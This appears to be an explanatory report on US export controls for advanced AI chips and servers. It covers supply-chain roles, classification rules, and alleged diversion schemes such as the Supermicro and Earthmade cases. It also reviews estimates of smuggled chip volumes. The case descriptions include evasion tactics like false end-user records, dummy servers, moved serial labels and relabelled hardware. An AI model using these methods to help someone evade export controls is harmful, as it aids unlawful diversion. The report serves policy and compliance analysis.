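# Diversion of computing hardware through distributors and assemblers, and the exporter's responsibility for reassembly in third countries

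## What hardware is controlled, and whose hands does it pass through?

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods may leave a country, who may receive them and how they may be used. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and to the computers built around those chips, chiefly to keep them out of China. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, use or country other than the one declared or authorised. Commonly, a company in a country such as Singapore buys servers in a sale that nobody objects to, and the same machines end up running in a Chinese data centre. They pass through distributors, assemblers and installers, only some of whom know about the diversion.

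The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These are the US export rules for commercial goods, including "dual-use" goods that have both civilian and military uses.

### One accelerator, from design to data centre

An AI accelerator is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training and running AI models consists mostly of such calculations. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. One of them, the H200, appears repeatedly in the rules, so it is a good example.

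Nvidia designs the H200 GPU in California but owns no chip factory. A foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. A packager then joins the GPU to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds it data, in a single sealed unit. TSMC does much of this packaging, and outside firms known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) do the rest.

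The packaged chip is a few centimetres across and useless on its own. A contract manufacturer, which assembles boards or machines to another company's order (Foxconn and Wistron are two large ones), mounts the chip on a module and fixes eight modules to a GPU baseboard. This wide circuit board has fast links that let the eight GPUs work together. Nvidia sells the baseboard to a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Gigabyte, which adds the chassis, ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and fans. The finished server weighs well over 100 kilograms. Several servers in one cabinet, with their network switches, make a rack. Some of Nvidia's newer products are whole racks, such as the GB200 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs and weighs more than a tonne. Nvidia also sells the H200 on a card that slides into an ordinary server and is small enough to fit in hand luggage.

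A large cloud company may buy straight from the server maker. Smaller buyers go through a distributor, which buys with the maker's authorisation, holds stock and offers credit. The distributor may sell to resellers who have no contract with the maker. An integrator turns servers, cabling and cooling into a working cluster and usually installs it on site. The servers end up in a data centre, whose operator may own them or only lease floor space to a tenant who does.

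Contracts vary, but ownership, shipping and information usually divide like this:

| Stage | Who owns the hardware | Who ships it onward | What the shipper knows about the next buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packager | The designer, as their customer | Foundry or packager, on the designer's order | The designer itself, which placed the order |
| Contract manufacturer | Usually still the designer | The contract manufacturer | The delivery address the designer gave |
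| Server maker | The server maker, once it has bought the boards | The server maker's plant, or a contractor's | The distributor that pays, and the end user named on the order |
| Distributor | The distributor, between one invoice and the next | A freight company, often straight from the plant | The reseller or integrator; the end user at second hand |
| Integrator | The integrator, or already the end user | The integrator's own crew | The site, if it does the installation |
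| Data centre | The operator or a tenant | Nobody, if the declaration was true | Its tenants, and seldom its tenants' customers |

A server maker may bill a distributor in Singapore but ship the servers from a plant in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia, the address on the order. Each company deals directly with the company that pays it, but learns about anyone further down the chain from a form, and whoever fills in the form may have a reason to lie. There can be four sales between Nvidia and the data centre that receives the machine.

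BIS also regulates the start of the supply chain, where a design company might front for a buyer in China. Foundries and packagers must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets its test for an "authorized" designer. BIS narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

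### What 3A090 and 4A090 cover

BIS sorts controlled goods by classification number, and entry 3A090 covers the chips. It classifies them mainly by total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Since late 2023 the top paragraph, 3A090.a, has covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Paragraph b covers a band of weaker chips, and paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory.

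Entry 4A090 covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain such chips. The baseboard, the server and the rack all fall under it because of the GPUs inside, so a chassis with the GPUs removed is not covered by 4A090.

Some machines are classified under other numbers because of another feature, most often encryption. In 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries for such machines, so that a server classified as an encryption product is still subject to the AI-chip control if it contains those chips.

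### What a licence is, and when a shipment needs one

A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction, with a specified item, quantity, recipient and use. The party that wants to ship applies to BIS, and other departments, including State and Defense, can review the application. BIS announces in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case.

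Most goods need no licence. According to *What is a reexport?*, an overview for foreign companies from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whether an item needs one depends on its classification number, its ultimate destination, and who will use it and for what. Suppose that in June 2026 a distributor wanted to send an H200 server to Malaysia. The server was controlled under its classification number, but BIS was not enforcing any restriction on Malaysia as a destination. The distributor could ship it to a Malaysian bank without a licence, but would have needed one to ship it to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company, and BIS would have presumed denial.

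The rules cover three kinds of movement. Shipping the server from California to Singapore is an export. Sending it from Singapore to Hong Kong is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another. Selling it to a different company in Singapore is an in-country transfer, a change of hands or use within one foreign country. Any of the three may need a US licence, so a firm that has never operated in the United States can break US law by transferring a server within its own city without one. BIS can respond with civil penalties or by barring the firm from receiving US exports.

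An H200 server assembled in Taiwan may never enter the United States. BIS claims authority over it mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to foreign-made items produced with specified US technology, software or equipment. A separate de minimis rule exempts foreign products whose share of controlled US content is below a set percentage.

### The rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS created the two entries and began to require a licence to ship these items to China, citing China's military modernisation and surveillance. It extended the requirement to Macau in January 2023. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, modified versions of its chips, which had slower chip-to-chip links and stayed under BIS's limit at the time.

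A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote 3A090, replacing the link speed test with one for performance density, which ended the A800 workaround. It also extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which are based on security and missile concerns, and D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. Mondaq's legal summary, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, counts 43 countries and describes the extension as a move against Chinese use of transshipment, the routing of goods through intermediate places. BIS presumed approval for most of the added countries, so the aim was more to monitor transactions than to stop them.

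The 2023 rule, in force from 17 November that year, also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the company itself was located. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil were on none of the three lists. Local firms there could buy without a licence but subsidiaries of Chinese companies could not, so the exporter had to tell them apart.

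The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, would have ended that arrangement. This AI Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licence requirement, with tiers of countries and a list of exceptions. It also added a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work. BIS never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025, under the Trump administration, that it would not do so, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

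The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into the section that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stopped enforcing, so exporters asked whether the test still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so declining to enforce the rule's newer version had not suspended it. That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but for a year a seller could read the section and be honestly unsure whether the test applied, which matters to anyone who has to prove what the seller knew.

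Meanwhile a lawful route to China opened. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales there, and BIS changed its review policy on 15 January 2026. The text, in the Federal Register (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fit under both ceilings. An applicant has to certify several things:

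- US customers will not wait longer for their orders because of the sale, and production for China will not take foundry capacity from chips meant for US users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below 50% of what the maker has shipped for use in the United States. A maker with 400,000 units delivered at home could send at most 200,000.
- An independent laboratory in the United States, with no stake in the deal, will test samples from each shipment before it leaves.
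- The recipient will screen its own customers and block remote use by barred parties.

The applicant also lists remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there.

This channel covers only exports from the United States directly to buyers in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports from third countries and for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Singapore reseller with spare H200s cannot use it. It also doesn't help a Chinese buyer who wants Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are well over the TPP ceiling. The remaining demand for smuggled chips is for those above the ceiling and for H200s beyond the quantity BIS licenses. That quantity was still small in November 2026, when *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its AI chips from abroad* (The Tech Portal, 2026) described the licensed shipments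 as limited.

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, restricted the rental of computing power to Chinese companies, and began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for US-headquartered recipients. The text uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the term. In its announcement, the agency credited the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this as a sign that the government was split over issuing the new rules.

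Until that day, a company in Singapore or Malaysia could generally buy advanced chips without a licence, provided neither it nor its parent was from China or another embargoed country. Singapore and Malaysia served as transit countries because the first sale was lawful and no licensing officer looked at the buyer before the goods left.

### Diversion, lawful sale and rented computing power

A Chinese buyer's possession of a chip does not prove diversion, since BIS may have licensed the sale. Chips can also be diverted without entering China. For example, if a Singapore distributor declares a local university as the end user and then sells the servers to a Chinese company's office in the same city, it has made an unlicensed in-country transfer.

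Renting computing capacity is harder to classify. A Chinese company can train its models over the internet on machines in a Malaysian data centre. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that Chinese companies had been able to do this even though they could not receive the same chips. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. On that view, a company in Shanghai could rent a server in Johor without either party breaking the rules, and an inspector would have found every machine at the location stated in its paperwork.

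Since 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the hardware is going to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Data centres that link their sites into one pool have to count the sites' combined TPP. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts. A data centre that starts below the threshold and later crosses it also needs a licence, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer even if the hardware stays in place.

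Lawyers dispute how much of this is new. BIS wrote that its older headquarters test had always covered hardware bought on behalf of a Chinese company, including cases where that company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing capacity. It urged companies that had read the test more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster describes such statements about past deployments as contestable, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for all parts of the rule, since the agency had backed a bill on remote access that Congress has not passed. The old advice and the new reading are partly compatible, because the advice concerned the service of renting out computing power, while BIS now considers for whom the exporter made the earlier shipment of hardware. This distinction works for a data centre built around one Chinese tenant, but it is much less convincing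 for one that found such a tenant a year after the servers arrived.

A GPU's paperwork may be in order at every stage that anyone checks, even if the GPU enters Malaysia inside a server, leaves as a loose module and goes into a different chassis elsewhere. Does the licence requirement still apply to the GPU after each reassembly? If it ends up with a barred buyer, which of the companies that made, owned, shipped or vouched for it is responsible?

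## How have finished servers reached barred buyers, and how many?

The simplest form of diversion is to ship a server whole. Such servers make up most of the hardware, by value, in US smuggling prosecutions since 2025. Prosecutors allege that these servers left the factory and reached China fully assembled, and that smugglers changed only the paperwork and boxes on the way.

The charging papers in separate cases describe much the same route:

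1. A company in a country with no licence requirement orders the servers. In some cases a US reseller orders them and names such a company as its customer.
2. Someone gives the manufacturer false papers that name a permitted end user.
3. The manufacturer or reseller ships the servers to the transit country, usually Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Until November 2026 this step needed no licence, so the shipping records may be accurate up to here.
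4. A logistics company repacks the servers in unmarked boxes.
5. The boxes go on to China, a re-export for which nobody has a licence.

No licensing officer was involved, so the manufacturer's compliance staff were usually the only people who could question the end-user papers before the servers left. The papers had to remain convincing as the orders grew.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to divert servers made by the California company Supermicro to China. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and was still a board member and its senior vice president of business development when charged; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice summarized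 the indictment in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, with a footnote asking readers to treat every fact in it as an allegation. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro, which is not a defendant, has acknowledged that it is the company concerned.

The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw and Chang worked closely with brokers who had customers in China. Prosecutors say the two men directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm ("Company-1") to order Supermicro servers as if for the firm's own use. The servers held Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs and the newer, more powerful B200. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1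 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then hired a logistics firm to put them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors trace only about $510 million worth of them to China, shipped between late April and mid-May 2025. For the rest, they claim more vaguely, in an indictment passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers and that brokers diverted "most" of what it ordered at the defendants' direction. The largest item in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips depends on how much of the $2.5 billion one counts.

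Supermicro had to approve each allocation internally, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly sent it false records showing Company-1 as the end user. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which follows the indictment in more detail, recounts that the compliance team still put holds on shipments and began audits as the purchases rose. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly managed the auditors' access with Company-1's executives, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

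An auditor can check an end-user statement by asking to see the servers. Prosecutors say that, to pass such inspections, the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical copies, at the places where Company-1 was supposedly keeping the real ones. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers in August 2025, but the real machines had allegedly already gone to China. One auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

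Quartz (2026) reports that BIS froze all outbound shipments to the company within days of the audit being steered to a compliant reviewer, and had not lifted the freeze when prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026. Commerce Department officials also made an inspection visit. On 18 December 2025, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras at a warehouse rented by Company-1 allegedly recorded Sun and another broker unpacking dummy servers. The two men used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved them onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with a manufacturer's sales records, which is presumably why the men moved the stickers. Sun then answered the officials' questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

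Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified Company-1 as OBON Corp of Bangkok and listed the Chinese technology group Alibaba among several end customers, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters (2026) could not verify this or immediately reach OBON. An Alibaba spokesperson told Bloomberg that Alibaba has no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment. Prosecutors have charged neither OBON nor Alibaba.

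If Bloomberg is right, the route began with a real company that had a believable reason to buy. OBON created Siam AI, a Thai venture in national cloud computing, and announced in May 2024 that it would install Nvidia servers in what The American Bazaar describes as a small data centre in Bangkok. A small data centre would explain some orders, but hardly $2.5 billion worth. Siam AI's chief executive says he left OBON when he launched Siam AI, which he says had no part in any smuggling. There is disagreement over what Nvidia should have noticed about such a customer.

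*Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 as part of a deal with prosecutors. He admitted four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The deal requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. He is under home detention in New York, and a judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

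Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang, who lives in Taiwan, remains at large. The court first set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026 (Börse Express, *Super Micro Computer Aktie*, 2026). According to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026), the trial moved to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. By December, EconoTimes was reporting that Liaw was due in court on 3 May 2027. Sun's plea is the best evidence so far that the scheme happened, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did.

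### The Earthmade case

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Federal authorities arrested him on 1 October 2026 and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

Prosecutors say that Lui bought the servers through a US company, Earthmade, gave US manufacturers false documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and exported the servers there himself. Freight companies then carried them on to China. In this kind of scheme, the manufacturer sells to a customer in its own country and learns about the foreign end user from that customer's documents.

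Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* describes a purchase order to a US manufacturer for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million, and a packing list showing shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. If the email is genuine, it is evidence of where the servers went after Malaysia, which is usually hard to prove because the exporter's own records stop at the transit country.

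The price comes to about $281,000 a server. An H100 server usually holds eight GPUs, so the order would have included 216. At the same price, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers with about 8,500 GPUs. This estimate is rough because Lui is also accused of shipping servers with the older A100, which would have cost less.

Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports from the indictment that two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid Earthmade over $176 million in the first ten months of 2024. A seller normally pays a shipping company to carry goods, but these companies were paying the seller, in sums that look like the price of the servers.

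The end customer is less clear. An FBI official said that Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, and the Los Angeles Times reports the same from the indictment, but accounts of the 27-server order mention only a buyer in China. Prosecutors have not named the manufacturer. Kovar found a wide range of Supermicro-based servers and a single Dell model on Earthmade's website, which suggests where Earthmade usually bought its servers but does not establish who made the ones in these orders.

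Lui faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. The combined maximum sentence is 50 years in prison, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail because he might flee, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Court records listed no lawyer for him when he was arrested, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

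### The other federal cases

At least four other federal cases since 2025 concern Nvidia hardware bound for China. In August 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* announced the first, against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of the California company ALX Solutions. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025), ALX received "numerous payments" from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one of $1 million in January 2024. The article also reports that investigators found messages on the defendants' phones about shipping through Malaysia to evade U.S. law.

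In November the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) arrested four people in a scheme run from Tampa, Florida, and in March 2026 it charged three more people over servers supposedly sold to Thailand. In a Houston case, the company Hao Global reached a plea deal. The quantities in the table come mostly from Epoch AI, and the accounts of labels and buyers in Houston and Tampa come from EconoTimes.

| Defendants | Hardware | Declared buyer or route | Alleged concealment |
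|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, ALX Solutions (August 2025) | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars, or about 1,600 H100s | Through Malaysia | A false label on a shipment of December 2024 |
| Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen (November 2025) | 400 A100s | Janford Realtor, a property company with no completed deal | Falsified paperwork and fake contracts |
| Hao Global and others, Houston (2025) | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | A US warehouse | Nvidia's markings removed and the invented brand "SANDKYAN" applied |
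| Zheng, Kelly and English (March 2026) | Servers from a California hardware company | Thai companies named as purchasers | The Thai companies' names on the orders |

The nominal buyer is the least convincing part of several of these schemes. A property company with no completed deals has no use for 400 AI chips, and a seller could have checked its record in an afternoon. Company-1 in the Supermicro indictment was a much more plausible buyer, and its orders allegedly ran to billions of dollars.

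EconoTimes reviewed five prosecutions with 14 defendants and found guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce and Justice departments, in a joint statement of November 2026, counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. Prosecutors in Taiwan have also brought indictments, including one over 130 servers.

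### How many chips got through?

Prosecutions cover only the diversion that someone noticed, so researchers have tried to estimate the rest. They mostly count in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would give the same computing capacity. A smuggled B200 counts as more than one H100-equivalent, while the 400 A100s in the Tampa case amount to only 126.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. They multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market, which they put at 38 to 150, by the number of chips each vendor sells in a year, which they put at about 200 to 12,000. Near the geometric midpoints of those ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips, close to their estimate.

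CNAS's range for the number of vendors is fairly narrow because reporters had counted them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising online and spoke to 25 of them, and a month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Sales per vendor are far less certain, with the top of the range almost 60 times the bottom. Some sellers described selling dozens of chips a month, one described orders of 200 or 300, and another a single order of 2,000. Almost all the uncertainty in the estimate comes from this input, which is based on what a few sellers told reporters about their own business.

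Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing worldwide, used this method for half of its own estimate. For 2025 it widened the range of vendors to between 20 and 200, because there was less reporting that year. It also raised the ceiling on sales for April to July 2025, when the United States blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to be legal in China. Epoch then assumed about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors, and scaled the total up to include the rest. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

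The other half starts outside China. Epoch listed every publicly alleged diversion it could find in indictments and press reports, leaving out attempts known to have failed, and arrived at about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total in two ways:

- Downwards, because allegations can be wrong and not every diverted chip reaches China. Epoch treats reporting as about 80% accurate overall. It also assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers reached China.
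- Upwards, because nobody detects most smuggling. Epoch's median guess is that 25% of diverted computing power comes to light, with a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%).

The second adjustment has the larger effect. If the first one cuts 282,000 to around 150,000, and investigators and reporters have found a quarter of the total, the real figure is 600,000. It is 1.5 million if they have found a tenth, and under 190,000 if they have found four-fifths. These figures are close to Epoch's published result for this half, a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

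No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch used tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect 33%, as reference points. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The Supermicro case fits that argument quite well, but the argument still relies on analogy.

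Epoch combined the two halves, giving more weight to the diversion side, and estimated a median of about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's total.

Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk also extended the CNAS figure to cover 2025. Epoch compared the three estimates, and these are the results in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets:

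| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch's numbers are higher partly because it assumes a newer mix of chips, with more H100s and H200s in 2024 and about half Blackwells (the generation that includes the B200) in 2025.

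The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result, and Epoch used the CNAS ranges for its resale half. If the reporters of 2024 misjudged the market, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Only Epoch's diversion half draws on mostly separate evidence, and two cases make up nearly 90% of its 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, for about 111,000.

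Nobody has charged Megaspeed. Its figure comes from a gap in the records that Bloomberg reported. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, or they may have been in storage or at a site outside the count. Epoch's model allows for this by letting the diverted share of the Megaspeed chips fall to zero, but elsewhere Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. That is too confident, because its own diversion estimate extends down to 180,000 and one uncharged company accounts for well over a third of the evidence.

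Epoch's estimates could count the same chip more than once. Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so Epoch treats its diversion and resale estimates as two measurements of one quantity and does not add them together. But each estimate may also contain overlap. The list of diversions includes brokers known from press interviews by names such as "William" and "Mike", who together handled some 7,200 H100s, and some of those may have come from a company elsewhere on the list. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion worth of chips entered China between April and July 2025, including $400 million sold by a single reseller. The $510 million of Supermicro servers entered in the same months, and Epoch says it cannot tell how much of the $1 billion they account for. Vendors may also sell to one another, in which case multiplying the number of vendors by the sales of each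 counts a chip once for every vendor that sells it.

Epoch's method of combining its two estimates also makes the result look more precise than it is. Epoch repeatedly draws a value from each distribution and averages the pair. As it acknowledges, averaging narrows the range and pushes the median up, so the combined median is close to the resale figure even though the diversion figure has the larger weight. The narrower range is justified if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but they probably aren't entirely unrelated, because the estimates share some assumptions about the mix of chips and about 2025.

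The newer Earthmade case is a small test of the claim that much smuggling stays hidden. The charges came five months after Epoch published, and they concern shipments made two years earlier. Earthmade was not on Epoch's list, and its roughly 8,500 GPUs would add about 3% to the evidence, unless they already appear there under a broker's name. This supports the idea that detection comes late, but it gives little indication of whether the hidden part is three times the visible part or a quarter of it.

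### Nvidia's denials and the lawful trade

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stated in prepared remarks for Congress on 1 December 2026 that the company has complied with export control laws and has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports his statement and adds that prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in the Supermicro and Megaspeed matters, and that people familiar with the probes do not regard it as a target. According to Patel, Nvidia has also repeatedly argued that it cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels.

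These statements and Epoch's estimate can both be true, because Huang's denial is about what Nvidia believed when it sold the chips, while Epoch's figures are about where the chips are now. The estimate cannot show who knew about the diversion. Nvidia's denial is not evidence that the number is smaller, because a company that cannot see where its chips go after sale does not know how many were diverted.

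The H20 was the main Nvidia product that China could buy legally in the period Epoch covers. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is three times that, and even the bottom of its range is higher. The median is a little over half of everything China bought legally or made at home, which was roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch's figures.

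Lawful supply also affects the demand for smuggled chips. After the United States lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, grey-market demand appeared to fall at first. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch could not establish whether the grey market recovered.

Licensed H200 sales to China opened too late to affect any of these estimates. Trump authorised the sales in return for 25% of the revenue, but China approved the imports only in March 2026, according to The American Bazaar. In October the Los Angeles Times still described exports of the chip as heavily restricted, without giving a number. A reliable count of H200s delivered under licence would show how much of the demand lawful sales now meet. If that number is still small, Chinese buyers who want such chips have much the same reason to use brokers as they had in 2025.

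## How can hardware travel as parts and be assembled elsewhere?

In most of the federal cases, smugglers allegedly moved whole servers, but a server can be taken apart, and the parts are easier to carry. Prosecutors in the Tampa and Houston cases counted GPUs rather than servers. Malaysian authorities have also seized servers that a shipper had declared as electrical components.

Companies lawfully ship the same parts every day. A GPU made in Taiwan may go to a second country to be mounted on a baseboard, to a third to be assembled into a server, and back again if it fails. A carton of GPUs addressed to a factory in Penang is ordinary, and nothing about it shows whether the GPUs will leave the factory inside the servers that were ordered.

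### Which parts need a licence

Almost all of a server's computing power, as BIS measures it, is in the GPUs. Eight H200s have a combined TPP of about 126,000. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022), 4A090 covers "components" that contain a controlled chip, as well as whole computers and electronic assemblies. The EAR defines an electronic assembly as a set of connected electronic parts that performs a specific function, can be replaced as a unit and can normally be taken apart. A GPU module fits that definition, and so does a baseboard with its GPUs installed.

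A buyer who dismantles an H200 server therefore never reaches a point at which the GPUs are free of control. The rest of the machine is different:

| Part travelling alone | Usual classification | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| GPU chip or module | 3A090 or 4A090 | Needed for China and other listed countries, and since November 2026 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Baseboard with GPUs fitted | 4A090 | As for the GPU |
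| High-bandwidth memory | 3A090.c | Needed for China since December 2024 |
| Motherboard with ordinary processors | A low-level computer entry, such as 4A994 | Not needed for most destinations |
| Network card | Often an encryption entry, such as 5A992 | Not needed for most destinations |
| Chassis, fans, power supplies | EAR99 | Not needed for most destinations |

EAR99 is the residual category for goods that are subject to the EAR but not described by any entry on the control list. A seller can send EAR99 goods to most of the world without a licence from BIS. The main exceptions are embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, Russia (for a long list of goods since 2022), and foreign parties on the US Entity List. Sending controlled items to a listed party requires a licence, and for most listed parties, so does sending EAR99 goods.

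Server makers design an eight-GPU chassis, including its power and cooling, around one kind of baseboard, so someone who orders a thousand bare chassis presumably expects to have a thousand baseboards. BIS could add these chassis to the control list, but China has large server makers of its own and doesn't depend on imported ones, so the licence requirement works best on parts that Chinese factories cannot replace.

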